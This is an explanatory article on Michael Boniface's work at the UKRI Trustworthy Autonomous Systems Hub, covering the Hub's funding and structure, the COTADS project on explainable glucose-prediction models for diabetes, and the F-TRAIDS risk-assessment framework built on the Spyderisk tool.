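# Michael Boniface's role in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

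## What was the TAS Hub, and what was Boniface's job in it?

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, or TAS Hub, was a research centre that the University of Southampton ran with the University of Nottingham and King's College London from 2020. It coordinated the TAS programme, a British research effort to make robots and AI systems that deserve and win people's trust. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, paid for the programme, which was worth about £33 million. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, directed the Hub. Michael Boniface, a professor of information technology also at Southampton and director of its IT Innovation Centre, was the Hub's Impact Director.

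### Why UKRI wanted it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, learns, decides and acts with little or no human control. Driverless cars and drones are familiar examples. By 2020 companies were already running such systems in controlled conditions. UKRI (2021) was concerned that outside those conditions, where a system meets far more people and variables, it might do things that nobody foresaw. This could hurt someone, and it could also put the public off and stall the technology across the country.

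UKRI wanted safe systems, and it wanted people to adopt them. The second motive is plain in the University of Southampton's launch announcement, *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, where the business minister Nadhim Zahawi spoke of raising people's confidence so that automated cars could enter everyday life. The Nottingham partners were blunter in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, where they brought up genetically modified crops and fracking, two industries whose fortunes had depended on public opinion. UKRI asked for systems that were "demonstrably trustworthy" as well as trusted, which left less room for the programme to become public relations.

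### A thermostat, and what the words mean

In the November 2020 podcast episode *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*, host Sean Riley asked Ramchurn how autonomous systems differed from the automation people already have at home. Ramchurn answered that a washing machine follows fixed rules in a closed environment, so its owner can switch it on and go to work. A smart thermostat learns what temperature a household seems to like and sets the heating itself. Ramchurn described a study in which people disliked this feature and turned it off, because family members wanted different temperatures and one device was deciding for all of them.

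Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. The families who switched the feature off no longer trusted it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system deserve trust. A trustworthy thermostat would read the temperature accurately, balance the wishes of the people in the house fairly, and keep burglars from seeing its record of when the house is empty.

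Assurance is systematically gathered evidence and argument that a system meets stated requirements. For the thermostat, that might mean test results from many kinds of house and explicit reasoning linking them to a claim such as "the bedroom never falls below 16 degrees". Engineers call the resulting document an assurance case. The University of York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, a project with ties to the Hub, aimed to extend the method from safety to ethical claims.

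Responsibility concerns who must act, explain or answer when a system's decision does harm. If a thermostat shuts off the heating in January and an elderly tenant falls ill, the maker, the installer and the landlord might all bear some responsibility, and so might whoever moved the thermostat to a warmer shelf. (Riley's own device went wrong whenever somebody moved it.) UKRI distinguished several kinds of responsibility, including the duties of a role and moral, civil and criminal responsibility, and it wanted designers to make them traceable before anything failed.

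The Hub wanted autonomous systems that are "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". A system can be one without being the other. A family might switch off a well-made thermostat, which then does no good, or rely on a badly made one, which is dangerous. Horizon Digital Economy Research proposed testing trustworthiness through systematic assurance and certification, and trust through the more subjective judgement of users, industry and the public.

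Ramchurn doubted that laboratory testing could establish whether a system deserves trust. He told Riley that a technology may pass every test and still work badly once many people are making decisions around it. He had also found that people mostly expect these systems to be cleverer than they are, and lose trust when the systems disappoint them. Riley asked whether the Hub would eventually issue something like a kite mark, the British stamp of product quality. Ramchurn replied that plenty of people wanted one, and that the Hub meant to define best practices that would help. But a mark can't cover everything, because whether a system deserves trust also depends on its users, its setting and the law where it operates.

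### The Hub, the nodes and the money

The idea for the programme came from researchers, through the "Big Ideas" initiative of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the branch of UKRI that then managed the programme. From the start, UKRI divided the work between research nodes, which would each study one aspect of the problem in depth, and a single Hub, which would coordinate the nodes, run its own projects where they left gaps, and represent the whole programme to outsiders.

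UKRI announced the Hub in June 2020 and the nodes that autumn. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six nodes: functionality at Bristol, governance and regulation at Edinburgh, resilience at York, trust at Heriot-Watt, verifiability at Leicester and security at Lancaster. The Hub ran three programmes, for research, training, and "advocacy and engagement". The last took results to the public, companies and government, and brought back their questions. The University of Southampton's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* records that Hub researchers also answered official consultations, including one on regulating automated vehicles.

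Sources differ on whether there were six nodes or seven. The original plan had seven, the last of them on responsibility, and King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) still listed seven in April 2022, at £3 million each. The University of Southampton's undated page about the Hub lists six. The counts probably differ because UKRI never set up the responsibility node as planned. Instead, in February 2021 it opened a separate £3 million competition on responsibility, for up to four projects of £400,000 to £700,000 each. Counting those projects together as one node brings the total to seven.

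Published budget figures differ mainly because some cover the whole programme and others only the Hub. For the whole programme, Research Professional News' *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to ‘address key challenges’* put the budget at £34 million when it reported UKRI's announcement of the initiative. Southampton put it at £33 million in June 2020, and UKRI at £33.7 million in February 2021. For the Hub alone, UKRI's 2019 call for bids, which survives in ARPAS-UK's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, offered up to £11.7 million. Southampton rounded this to £12 million in 2020, and King's gave £11.7 million in 2022. Eike Schneiders, a researcher who worked at the Hub, lists a higher figure of £14,069,722 in *Selected projects*. UKRI's offer covered 80% of the full cost, which would therefore be up to £14.6 million, so Schneiders may be quoting a full-cost figure.

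UKRI funded the nodes directly. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019) reports that the December 2019 call set aside up to £20.5 million for them over 42 months. The Hub also set aside £4 million of its own grant for "pump-priming", meaning small awards that get an idea far enough to attract other support. Researchers outside the three partner universities could apply, and the Hub could start new projects as problems came up. Some of the awards were very small. Schneiders lists £18,149.50 for a system that listens for signs of pain in a patient's voice, and £14,000 for a study of how far people rely on legal advice from a language model. By June 2024, the University of Southampton (2024) reported a total of more than 70 projects, with over 170 partners, up from about 60 at the launch.

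### How Boniface came to the job

Boniface's background is in engineering. According to the University of Southampton's *Professor Michael Boniface*, he spent several years at the telecoms company Nortel Networks, where he worked on getting different suppliers' systems to operate together, and joined Southampton's IT Innovation Centre in 2000. For the next decade he worked on software that lets separate organisations share data and computing power.

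He then worked on large trial programmes funded by the European Union. EXPERIMEDIA (2011 to 2015) tested new media services on live audiences, including through a mixed-reality ski competition. FLAME (2017 to 2020) ran similar trials of services on 5G networks in Bristol, Barcelona, London and Sicily. In FLAME he also managed a €2.1 million fund that brought in smaller companies, and 24 companies ran more than 30 trials. The University of Southampton's current profile of him credits him with over 50 real-world trials in all.

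By the time the Hub opened, he had moved towards health data and AI. He worked on predictive models for people who manage chronic lung disease at home, and during the pandemic he studied whether home oxygen readings could show that a Covid patient was getting worse. The Hub does not appear to have published its reasons for choosing him, but his experience suited its work. It was going to give modest sums to dozens of teams and then show companies, hospitals and ministers the results, and he had done something similar in FLAME.

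The same profile connects him with two pieces of research at the Hub, COTADS and F-TRAIDS. In COTADS, people with diabetes, clinicians and data scientists worked together to design AI for managing the disease. F-TRAIDS was about how to assess the risks to an AI system's trustworthiness.

### Impact Director, Deputy Director

It is hard to say when Boniface took up his post. The University of Southampton's *Chair in Emerging Technologies, Susan Gourvenec, part of leadership team* (2020), from June of that year, lists Ramchurn as director, Gourvenec as Southampton's lead on the executive board and the computer scientist Wendy Hall as skills director, but does not mention Boniface. A 2022 copy of his staff page, the archived University of Southampton's *Professor Michael Boniface*, lists no Hub post among the titles at the top, though this is weak evidence because academics are slow to update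 such pages. The earliest dated use of "Impact Director" for him seems to be in the TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the brochure for an event that March.

The title "Deputy Director" is less well documented. Boniface's University of Southampton profile was using it by November 2024, and in July 2026 the profile still gave both "Deputy Director" and "Impact Director". But the March 2024 brochure lists Carmine Ventre of King's College London as Deputy Director and Boniface only as Impact Director. The Hub may have had more than one deputy, or Boniface may have gained the title later that year. Southampton's project page for the Hub gives him neither title, listing Ramchurn as lead researcher and Boniface as one of eleven "other researchers".

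Neither the Hub nor the university appears to have published a start date or a list of duties for either post. In British universities, "impact" usually means the effect of research on the world outside them. Advocacy and engagement is the closest of the Hub's three programmes to that meaning, so an Impact Director probably spent much of his time on it, though this is a guess from the title.

### The 2024 showcase

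Boniface's role is easiest to see in the Hub's showcase, held on 5 and 6 March 2024 at the Institution of Engineering and Technology in London. He welcomed attendees on the first morning and closed the same session ninety minutes later. In between, Ramchurn reviewed the programme's achievements, Craig Vear of Nottingham presented a musical robot for people with disabilities, and six speakers each covered a sector, from defence to transport. The brochure includes a short statement by Boniface on what the programme had done for society.

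Visitors to the 26 booths could see an AI system for sorting patients in emergency departments, robotic wheelchairs, software to spot forest pests early, and Kaspar, a robot that helps autistic children understand cause and effect. A jazz quartet had three AI players and one human. Several booths dealt with responsibility, including two on whether the people held responsible for an autonomous system in a hospital or on the road know enough about it and have enough control over it. The programme also had a drone company's talk on the future of warfare and a panel on regulation that included the Military Aviation Authority. Neither COTADS nor F-TRAIDS had a booth or session under its own name.

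The Hub billed the event as a celebration, and the brochure reflects that. It is good evidence of how widely the money had spread, but it contains much less about results. Most booth descriptions give a project's aim, such as reducing overcrowding in emergency departments, but no figure for progress towards it.

### After the Hub

A successor was already under way by then. In June 2023, ministers announced £31 million for work on responsible AI led by Southampton, in the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. The Herald identified the group as Responsible AI UK, led by Ramchurn, who became its chief executive. The subject had broadened from autonomous systems to AI in general. A year later, Southampton advertised for someone to manage the Hub's communications and "legacy impact", with a new website among the tasks.

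Boniface's next leadership post was in health research. In July 2025 the University of Southampton's *WSI Associate Director Professor Michael Boniface appointed to key research role* (2025) announced him as co-director designate of a proposed new phase of the Applied Research Collaboration (ARC) Wessex, which studies health and social care in the south of England. The post depended on a bid to the National Institute for Health and Care Research. That October, the university's *Over £16 million for health and care research* (2025) reported that the bid had won £16.3 million for April 2026 to April 2031. The article calls him co-director in one place and deputy director in others, but ARC Wessex's *About us* lists him as co-director, alongside the director, Catherine Bowen. He oversees the five research themes and is one of three leads for the data and technology theme, according to ARC Wessex's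 *Applied Research Collaboration Wessex 2026-2031* (2026).

In July 2026, Boniface's Southampton profile still described him as "currently the Impact Director" of the Hub. This is much more likely to be old text than a sign that he still held the post. The TAS Hub's *About Us*, a page of its online library, describes the whole four-year programme in the past tense. The profile also listed him as leading a theme on workforce and health systems at ARC Wessex, which is not among the five themes of ARC Wessex's new phase.

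## How did the COTADS project try to make AI for diabetes trustworthy?

Boniface was lead researcher on COTADS, a Hub-funded project on AI that predicts when someone with diabetes is at risk. According to the University of Southampton's *COdesigning Trustworthy Autonomous Diabetes Systems (COTADS)*, AI should become crucial in managing long-term illness, yet "technology-driven solutions are unlikely to be adopted". The team therefore wanted to start from people's medical needs and daily lives, particularly at times of change, such as leaving home or moving from a children's clinic to an adult one.

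Most of the published work concerns type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with it take insulin several times a day or wear a pump. Too much insulin can cause low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which may lead to a seizure or unconsciousness. Too little causes high glucose (hyperglycaemia), which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Many people now wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes from the fluid under the skin.

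Judging by the author list of its main paper, the project brought together Boniface's IT Innovation Centre, Southampton's computer scientists, medical physics and children's endocrinology staff from University Hospital Southampton, and human-computer interaction specialists from Bristol and University College London.

### Co-design, provenance and explanation

The IT Innovation Centre's *COTADS* describes a plan to combine co-design, provenance and explainable machine learning. Co-design means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Provenance is a record of where data and design decisions came from and how they were changed. Explainable machine learning methods show which inputs drove a model's prediction, and by how much.

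COTADS planned to use provenance records to link the workshops to the software. Suppose a student at a workshop says that constant alarms in lectures are unbearable, and the developers make the model slower to raise one. If the model later misses a dangerous drop in blood sugar, a provenance record would let an investigator trace the setting back to the student's request and see who agreed to it and on what evidence. This would help establish responsibility as well as trust. But COTADS does not appear to have published any results on provenance, so only the plan is known. The other two methods each led to a paper.

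### Predicting the next hour

Duckworth, Guy and colleagues (2022) built a model that warns of low or high glucose up to an hour ahead, which they describe in *Explainable Machine Learning for Real-Time Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia Prediction*. Christopher Duckworth, a researcher at Boniface's centre, was first author. Boniface was last author, usually the senior researcher's place in medical journals.

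The researchers used existing public records from CITY, an American clinical trial of glucose monitors in people aged 14 to 24 at 14 clinics. The trial deliberately recruited people whose glucose was poorly controlled. The records covered 153 of them and more than 28,000 days of monitoring.

At each sensor reading, the team calculated 36 inputs, or "features". These included the current glucose level, the hour, the day of the week, and the person's age, gender and latest HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months. Most of the others summarised the previous hour, day and week, using measures such as average glucose, how much it varied, the share of time it was too low, and the largest drop between two readings.

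The model then had to predict whether glucose would fall below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) or rise above 270 mg/dL (15 mmol/L) within the next 60 minutes. The average warning time was 44 minutes. The team removed readings that were already too low or too high, because counting them as predictions would have inflated the scores.

The researchers' main model used XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current reading is below 100. They compared this model with two simpler methods. The first was an alarm that predicted a low whenever glucose fell below 110 mg/dL and a high whenever it rose above 240. The second was logistic regression, which adds up the inputs after multiplying each by a fixed weight. They chose logistic regression to imitate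 the basic alerts on existing monitors.

The COTADS researchers trained the models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. No person's readings appeared in both parts, so the models could not score well simply by matching test readings to people in the training data.

| Target and method | AUROC | Average precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: plain alarm | 0.811 | 0.121 | 71.6% | 90.6% |
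| Low: logistic regression | 0.930 | 0.244 | 90.5% | 82.7% |
| Low: XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.953 | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| High: plain alarm | 0.733 | 0.258 | 59.5% | 87.2% |
| High: logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.453 | 81.7% | 75.2% |
| High: XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.931 | 97.0% | 93.1% |

AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a reading that came before a low (or high) than to one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Average precision is roughly the share of warnings that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser warning thresholds. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the method flags, and specificity is the share of safe readings that it does not flag.

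The practical gain from XGBoost was fewer false alarms. If 25 of every 1,000 readings came shortly before a low, about the rate the published scores imply, the plain alarm would flag 18 of the 25, along with 92 safe readings. XGBoost would flag 24, along with 6 safe ones. Logistic regression would flag 23, but with 169 false warnings. People who hear that many false warnings start to ignore them, and Duckworth and colleagues made reducing this "alarm fatigue" one of their main aims.

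### One prediction, from inputs to explanation

A model made of many trees is hard to interpret, so the team used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to explain its predictions. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a prize among players who won it together. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the prize is the difference between a given prediction and the model's average prediction.

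In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of low glucose from only two inputs, the current sensor reading and the change since the previous one. A 19-year-old's sensor reads 98 mg/dL at three in the afternoon, which is a healthy level, but glucose has dropped by 14 mg/dL since the previous reading. Without either input, the model gives the average risk, 2%. It gives 20% with the current reading alone, 16% with the drop alone, and 60% with both.

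Each input's share of that 60% depends on which one is added first. The reading adds 18 percentage points if it comes first (from 2% to 20%) and 44 if it comes second (from 16% to 60%). Its Shapley value is the average, 31. The drop adds 14 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 27. The starting 2% and the two Shapley values add up to 60%. The explanation is therefore that the model predicts a 60% risk mainly because glucose is at 98 and has just fallen fast, and that the two facts matter about equally.

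With 36 inputs there are almost 69 billion combinations to consider, but a version of SHAP made for tree models finds the values efficiently. (For models like this one the software usually works in log-odds, a different scale for probability, but it divides the credit in the same way.)

Averaged over everyone in the study, the current glucose reading mattered most, as expected. Time of day was also important and, for predicting lows, so was a sudden drop in the past hour. The team found it more interesting that the share of time spent low over the past week also helped to predict the next low. That share reflects a person's habits, which they could change.

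### How explanations became advice

The team produced personal recommendations by taking a month of one person's data, finding the inputs that contributed most to the predictions of low and high glucose, and describing those inputs in plain words on a prototype dashboard. In their example, a randomly chosen user's glucose tended to go high at particular times, with a peak around 21:00, and the suggestion was to consider insulin doses around the evening meal.

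The advice is sensible, but it goes beyond the model's findings, because the model had no data on insulin or food. It had learned that the hour helped to predict highs for this person, and the researchers added the evening meal as an explanation from general knowledge. The reason might instead be a dose that is too small, a late snack, or stress. The paper's wording also shifts from prediction to cause. In the abstract, the researchers write that SHAP finds what "has led to predictions of risk", but in the discussion they write about what "led to increased risk".

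Duckworth and colleagues list the missing insulin and carbohydrate data among their limitations, and also wanted data on exercise, stress, sickness and drinking. They made predictions only for people who had worn the sensor for at least 80% of the previous week, and warn that accuracy would fall for anyone who wore it less. They also gave up a little accuracy to keep the explanations readable. Adding two more measures of glucose raised average precision for lows from 0.953 to 0.959, but the overlap between measures would have made it harder to tell which kind of information mattered.

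### What happened when people met a model

The second paper, *Computational notebooks as co-design tools* (Ayobi, Hughes and colleagues, 2023), tested co-design by showing a machine learning model to young adults with diabetes, family carers and clinicians. The eight people who wrote the glucose paper all took part in this one too, but Amid Ayobi was first author and Aisling Ann O'Kane last, so the human-computer interaction researchers probably led it.

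The researchers used a computational notebook, a document that mixes text, runnable code and charts. Patients rarely see these notebooks, which are a common tool in data science. This one contained interactive charts of the data and an example model that predicted health risk in diabetes care. The researchers ran co-design workshops with it and later interviewed participants about the experience.

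Participants particularly valued the charts, which helped people from different backgrounds learn from one another and think about what good or harm the model might do. Participants also made fictional feature importance plots, which let people who can't write code criticise a model. A feature importance plot is normally a bar chart of how much each input counts in a model, like the SHAP ranking described above, but the fictional ones show what their makers think should count. For example, a student might draw a tall bar for exam stress, and the developers would see that they had no data on it.

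Participants also had difficulty running the notebook's code cells, the blocks of program that a reader has to start to see a result. The project had to manage "information asymmetries and power imbalances" as well. These may have arisen because the data scientist knows what the code does, the doctor knows what the numbers mean, and a 17-year-old may not want to contradict either of them. Sharing a screen doesn't remove these differences, and a tool made for programmers may even widen them.

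Ayobi and colleagues recommend using notebooks early in a model's development, when users' needs can still change the design. It is not clear that COTADS did this. The glucose paper describes no workshops, and its model could use only data that an American trial had already recorded. The two papers are better read as separate tests of two methods than as one finished system that patients helped to design.

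### Does an explanation make a model trustworthy?

Duckworth and colleagues chose SHAP partly because it offers "mathematical guarantees of trustworthiness". These guarantees apply only to the explanation. The main one, local accuracy, is that the contributions add up to the model's prediction, as they did in the example above. This holds even when the prediction is wrong. The team also argued that SHAP's transparency helps to ensure that the model treats everyone fairly. It might, but the paper gives no separate accuracy figures for men and women or for different ages, which would be a more direct check.

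An explanation of a model is also a poor guide to causes in the body. In *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events*, Rehman, Contreras and colleagues (2025) used data that included meals and insulin for 179 adults to predict low and high blood glucose in the four hours after eating. Carbohydrate raises blood glucose, yet it did not stand out as an important input by itself, so someone who read the SHAP chart as a list of causes would wrongly conclude that food hardly matters. The researchers suggest that the sensor readings already contained much of the predictive information, and that people log their meals inconsistently.

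The opposite mistake is also possible. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* (Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues, 2026) studied emergency patients at 11 Spanish hospitals, a different task from forecasting with a sensor. Among the younger patients, a body temperature above 36°C, kidney disease and a somewhat low platelet count together pointed to high glucose. This does not mean that cooling a patient would treat high glucose.

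Explanations may be more useful to the people who build models. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) argue that a model used to suggest insulin doses should make physiological sense as well as be accurate, and they used SHAP to help check this. If a model had learned that insulin raises glucose, a developer could see that in the explanations and reject the model before any patient relied on it. This seems a sounder use of explanations than reassuring patients, because here they can give reasons not to trust the model.

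The test was retrospective, meaning that the model "predicted" events that had already happened. It used data from about 38 people, a quarter of the 153, all of whom came from the same trial as the training data. The margins of error look tiny (for lows, the AUROC was 0.998 at both ends of the range), but they probably reflect the huge number of readings more than the small number of people. Nobody received a warning and acted on it, so it would take a clinical trial to find out whether warnings prevent lows, or whether people would come to ignore them or overreact.

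### Where the method stands now

Many other teams have built glucose models in the several years since the two COTADS papers came out. *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction* (Yang, Abudukeremu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 270 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.926 for predicting low and high glucose among those that reported enough detail to pool. *Transforming hypoglycemia prediction in adult type 1 diabetes* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked at 18 studies of low glucose in adults and found an AUROC of 0.88. The COTADS score of 0.998 is well above both. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't prove that anything was wrong, but a result this far above the others needs to be repeated on other people's data before anyone relies on it.

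Few teams do that. Yang and colleagues found that only 4.0% of the 270 studies had tested a model on an outside group of patients, and only two studies had tested one prospectively, on events still to come. They found no randomised trials showing that these models improve outcomes that matter to patients. Seven studies (2.6%) had looked at how a model would work in practice for its users. The notebook workshops therefore look more unusual than they might have in 2023. COTADS's premise about adoption also remains largely untested, since hardly anyone has checked whether patients take up these tools.

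The review scored each study on eight signs of readiness for the clinic. The glucose paper would seem to meet three: real patient data, separate people for training and testing, and results at a stated alarm threshold. It does not meet the other five, which include outside testing and checking calibration (whether a predicted 60% risk comes true about 60% of the time). That still puts it towards the top of the field, because only 37 of the 270 studies met three or more criteria, and none met more than four.

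SHAP is still commonly used, though Yang and colleagues caution that its results "are not causal" and can be unstable when inputs overlap or when new patients differ from earlier ones, a problem known as data drift. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* examines this problem in glucose models that combine XGBoost and SHAP almost exactly as COTADS did.

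More recently, *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor-Based Comparative Framework* (2026) tested models' behaviour directly. It gives SHAP explanations for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and reports how predictions changed when the researchers altered the recent glucose readings. Lowering the readings raised the predicted risk of low glucose in all three main types of model, as it should, but the average rise ranged from about 40 percentage points in one type to as much as 82 in another.

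Other researchers have moved from explaining a model's predictions to finding what would change them. *SSM-CGM* (Isaac, Collin and Patel, 2025) describes a model that forecasts how glucose would respond to planned changes in signals such as heart rate. GlucoLens, the system in *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways*, looks for small changes that would have turned a predicted high into a normal result. These outputs are closer to the advice the COTADS dashboard was meant to give, but they still come from a model and will be wrong if it relies on a correlation that isn't causal.

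Rehman and colleagues went further and used their predictions to adjust insulin doses, though only for ten simulated patients. Time spent below 54 mg/dL, a seriously low glucose level, fell from 4.6% to 2.9%, while time above 180 mg/dL rose from 6.8% to 11.2%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the patient, and a parent who fears lows at night may see it differently from an adult with early eye damage.

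There is little evidence from real patients. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Glucose Prediction and Glycemic Management in Diabetes*, the clearest comes from a study of an AI-driven programme for 118 adults with type 2 diabetes, whose HbA1c fell by an average of 0.67 percentage points in three months. None of these adults took insulin, but the young people in the COTADS studies do, and bad advice about a dose could give them dangerously low blood sugar within hours.

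## How did F-TRAIDS turn trustworthiness into a risk assessment?

Boniface's other Hub project, F-TRAIDS (Foundations of a Trustworthiness Risk Assessment Framework for AI Systems), was about assessing AI systems of any kind, whereas COTADS dealt with AI for a single disease. The F-TRAIDS team borrowed its method from computer security. Security engineers work out how a break-in could happen, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then decide which precautions are worth taking. The team wanted to do the same for the ways an AI system can become untrustworthy, and to automate most of the work.

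The F-TRAIDS project lasted five months. The University of Southampton's *Foundations of a Trustworthiness Risk Assessment Framework for AI Systems (F-TRAIDS)* lists Boniface as lead researcher. The other team members were Steve Taylor and Mike Surridge, who both work on security risk, and Laura Carmichael, a data governance researcher with a law degree.

The project's page on the IT Innovation Centre's website, *F-TRAIDS*, spells the name both "F-TRAIDS" and "F-TRIADS", though the full title has no word beginning with D. It also lists two funders: Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and the TAS Hub. The Hub is much more likely, because the page links to an entry among the 2022–23 research projects on the Hub's website, and the team promised a workshop for the Hub's researchers. The sentence about Horizon Europe also appears, with only the name and length changed, on the centre's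 page for a project that the EU did fund, so it is probably left over from a template.

### Assets, threats, consequences and controls

F-TRAIDS started from ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information security risk. An asset is anything of value to an organisation, such as a hospital's patient database. A threat is a possible cause of harm to it, such as a thief who guesses a password. The consequence is the resulting damage, here the loss of the database's confidentiality. A control is a measure that reduces the risk, such as a second check at login. The analyst estimates how likely each consequence is and how much it would matter, combines the two into a risk level, and adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable.

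*Automated Knowledge-Based Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phillips, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an *IEEE Access* paper that Boniface co-wrote, points out that the standard gives analysts little guidance on how to find threats. An analyst could in theory find every risk by listing every valid combination of asset, threat and weakness, but nobody can do that by hand for any sizeable network.

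Security engineers have long treated confidentiality, integrity and availability as things that data can lose. The F-TRAIDS team planned to add three "virtuous attributes" to the list: explainability, transparency and data quality. Suppose a bank uses a model that gives a reason for each refused loan. The model is the asset, and explainability is something it can lose. One threat is that developers replace it with a more accurate model that nobody can interpret. The consequence is that refused applicants can't find out why, and a control might be requiring someone to test a model's explanations before it goes live.

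The comparison with security is imperfect, because a database usually loses its confidentiality through a particular event, while a model's design may make it impossible to explain from the start. But the Southampton group had already extended the scheme in this way when it modelled breaches of data protection law as threats.

There was also some demand for extending the current ISO standard. One participant in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of people working in industry, complained that it did not cover threats specific to AI.

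### How Spyderisk works out a risk

The software was Spyderisk, which the team called the System Security Modeller (SSM) at the time. It grew out of 20 projects at Boniface's centre since 2008. Phillips and colleagues demonstrate it on a 2014 attack in which hackers got into a German steel mill's network and damaged a blast furnace.

The analyst first draws the system as it should work, with no attacker. The steel mill drawing had 13 assets, including the staff, a laptop, an email program, two networks and the furnace, and 19 relations between them, such as which person uses which program. Spyderisk then adds what the analyst left out, which for the steel mill was 104 assets and 667 relations, many of them routes that data could take through the networks.

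Next, Spyderisk searches the drawing for threats. It uses a knowledge base of assets, threats and controls that experts have written in advance. The knowledge base for computer networks holds 595 general kinds of threat. Each has a matching pattern, a small arrangement of assets and relations that must be present for the threat to arise. For instance, a malicious email attachment can do damage only where somebody reads email on a computer. Spyderisk adds the threat wherever its pattern occurs. It found 871 threats in the steel mill in less than a minute.

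Each asset also has trustworthiness levels, which express how far the analyst expects it to behave well. A person has six, including "astuteness", the ability to avoid insecure behaviour and spot a deception. The knowledge base supplies default levels, which the analyst can change. In the steel mill, the ordinary staff kept the default astuteness of Medium and the system administrator got High. Internet users had Very Low trustworthiness because some are bound to be attackers. Likelihood is the inverse of trustworthiness, so High trustworthiness gives a Low likelihood of trouble.

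The calculation starts with every threat at the lowest likelihood. Spyderisk then raises each threat's likelihood according to the trustworthiness levels it depends on. The threat's consequence becomes as likely as the threat itself, which lowers the trustworthiness of the asset it damages. Other threats that depend on that asset then become more likely too, so Spyderisk repeats the calculation until a full round changes nothing. It is certain to stop because likelihoods can only rise, trustworthiness can only fall, and each scale has only a few levels.

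Spyderisk uses two rules to keep the arithmetic simple. If an attack needs several things to go wrong together, Spyderisk uses the likelihood of the least likely one. If several threats could cause the same consequence, it uses only the likelihood of the most likely threat. A control sets a maximum likelihood for the threat it addresses.

An earlier version of Spyderisk used a Bayesian network to calculate probabilities, but the team dropped it because users would have had to supply too many numbers. Spyderisk now uses likelihood levels, each about ten times as likely as the one below, so ignoring a much less likely route to a consequence makes little difference. However, ten separate routes of equal likelihood could together raise a consequence by a whole level, and Spyderisk would count them as one.

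Finally, the software looks up each combination of likelihood and impact in a table to get a risk level. The analyst only has to set the impact for the things that matter most, in this case the furnace, because the chains of threats connect everything else to it. The table ranks rare disasters above frequent nuisances, partly because of "anecdotal evidence" that people overestimate how well they would handle a rare event.

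For the steel mill, Spyderisk rated loss of control over the furnace as Medium likelihood and High risk. The most likely route began with an employee opening a malicious attachment on the laptop. The attacker then crossed from the office network to the plant network, took over a workstation and fed false data to the furnace. When the researchers added a firewall between the two networks, the likelihood fell to Low and the risk to Medium. A second firewall rule and a certified router reduced the likelihood to Negligible. The main remaining threat, which one of the controls had created, was that the administrator might lose an access card and be unable to get into the building.

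### From corrupted data to wrong predictions

The clearest published example of the method applied to AI is a later paper, *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, in which Boniface's colleagues Senior and Taylor extend Spyderisk. They presented it at a workshop in October 2025 and did the work for THEMIS 5.0, an EU-funded project on AI that helps people make decisions. Boniface is not an author, and the paper does not mention F-TRAIDS.

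Senior and Taylor added machine learning models to the knowledge base as a type of software, and training data as a type of data. They then described what can go wrong between the two. In an invented case, a hospital trains a model to predict low blood glucose, but a faulty import program has marked some dangerous lows as safe. Their chain has four threats:

1. The training data has lost its integrity, so the training algorithm becomes unreliable.
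2. The unreliable algorithm produces wrong parameters, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.
3. The wrong parameters make the model unreliable.
4. The unreliable model makes inaccurate predictions.

Each threat is a separate entry in the knowledge base. Spyderisk joins the threats into this chain because the consequence of one is the cause of the next, so nobody has to write out the chain for a particular hospital.

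Validation, which means checking the trained model before anyone relies on it, can prevent the fourth threat, because the hospital can reject the model if the check reveals the wrong parameters. Senior and Taylor give no likelihoods for the chain, so every level in this table is illustrative. The levels are based on the assumptions that the analyst rates the integrity of the training data as Medium, that likelihood moves one link along the chain per round, and that validation catches most bad models and so limits the likelihood of the last threat to Low.

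| Consequence | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final level with validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm unreliable | Negligible | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Parameters wrong | Negligible | Negligible | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model unreliable | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Predictions inaccurate | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Medium | Low |

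A fifth round would change nothing, so the calculation would end there. Validation does not change the first three rows, because the data is still corrupt and the model is still bad. It only makes the hospital less likely to use the model's predictions.

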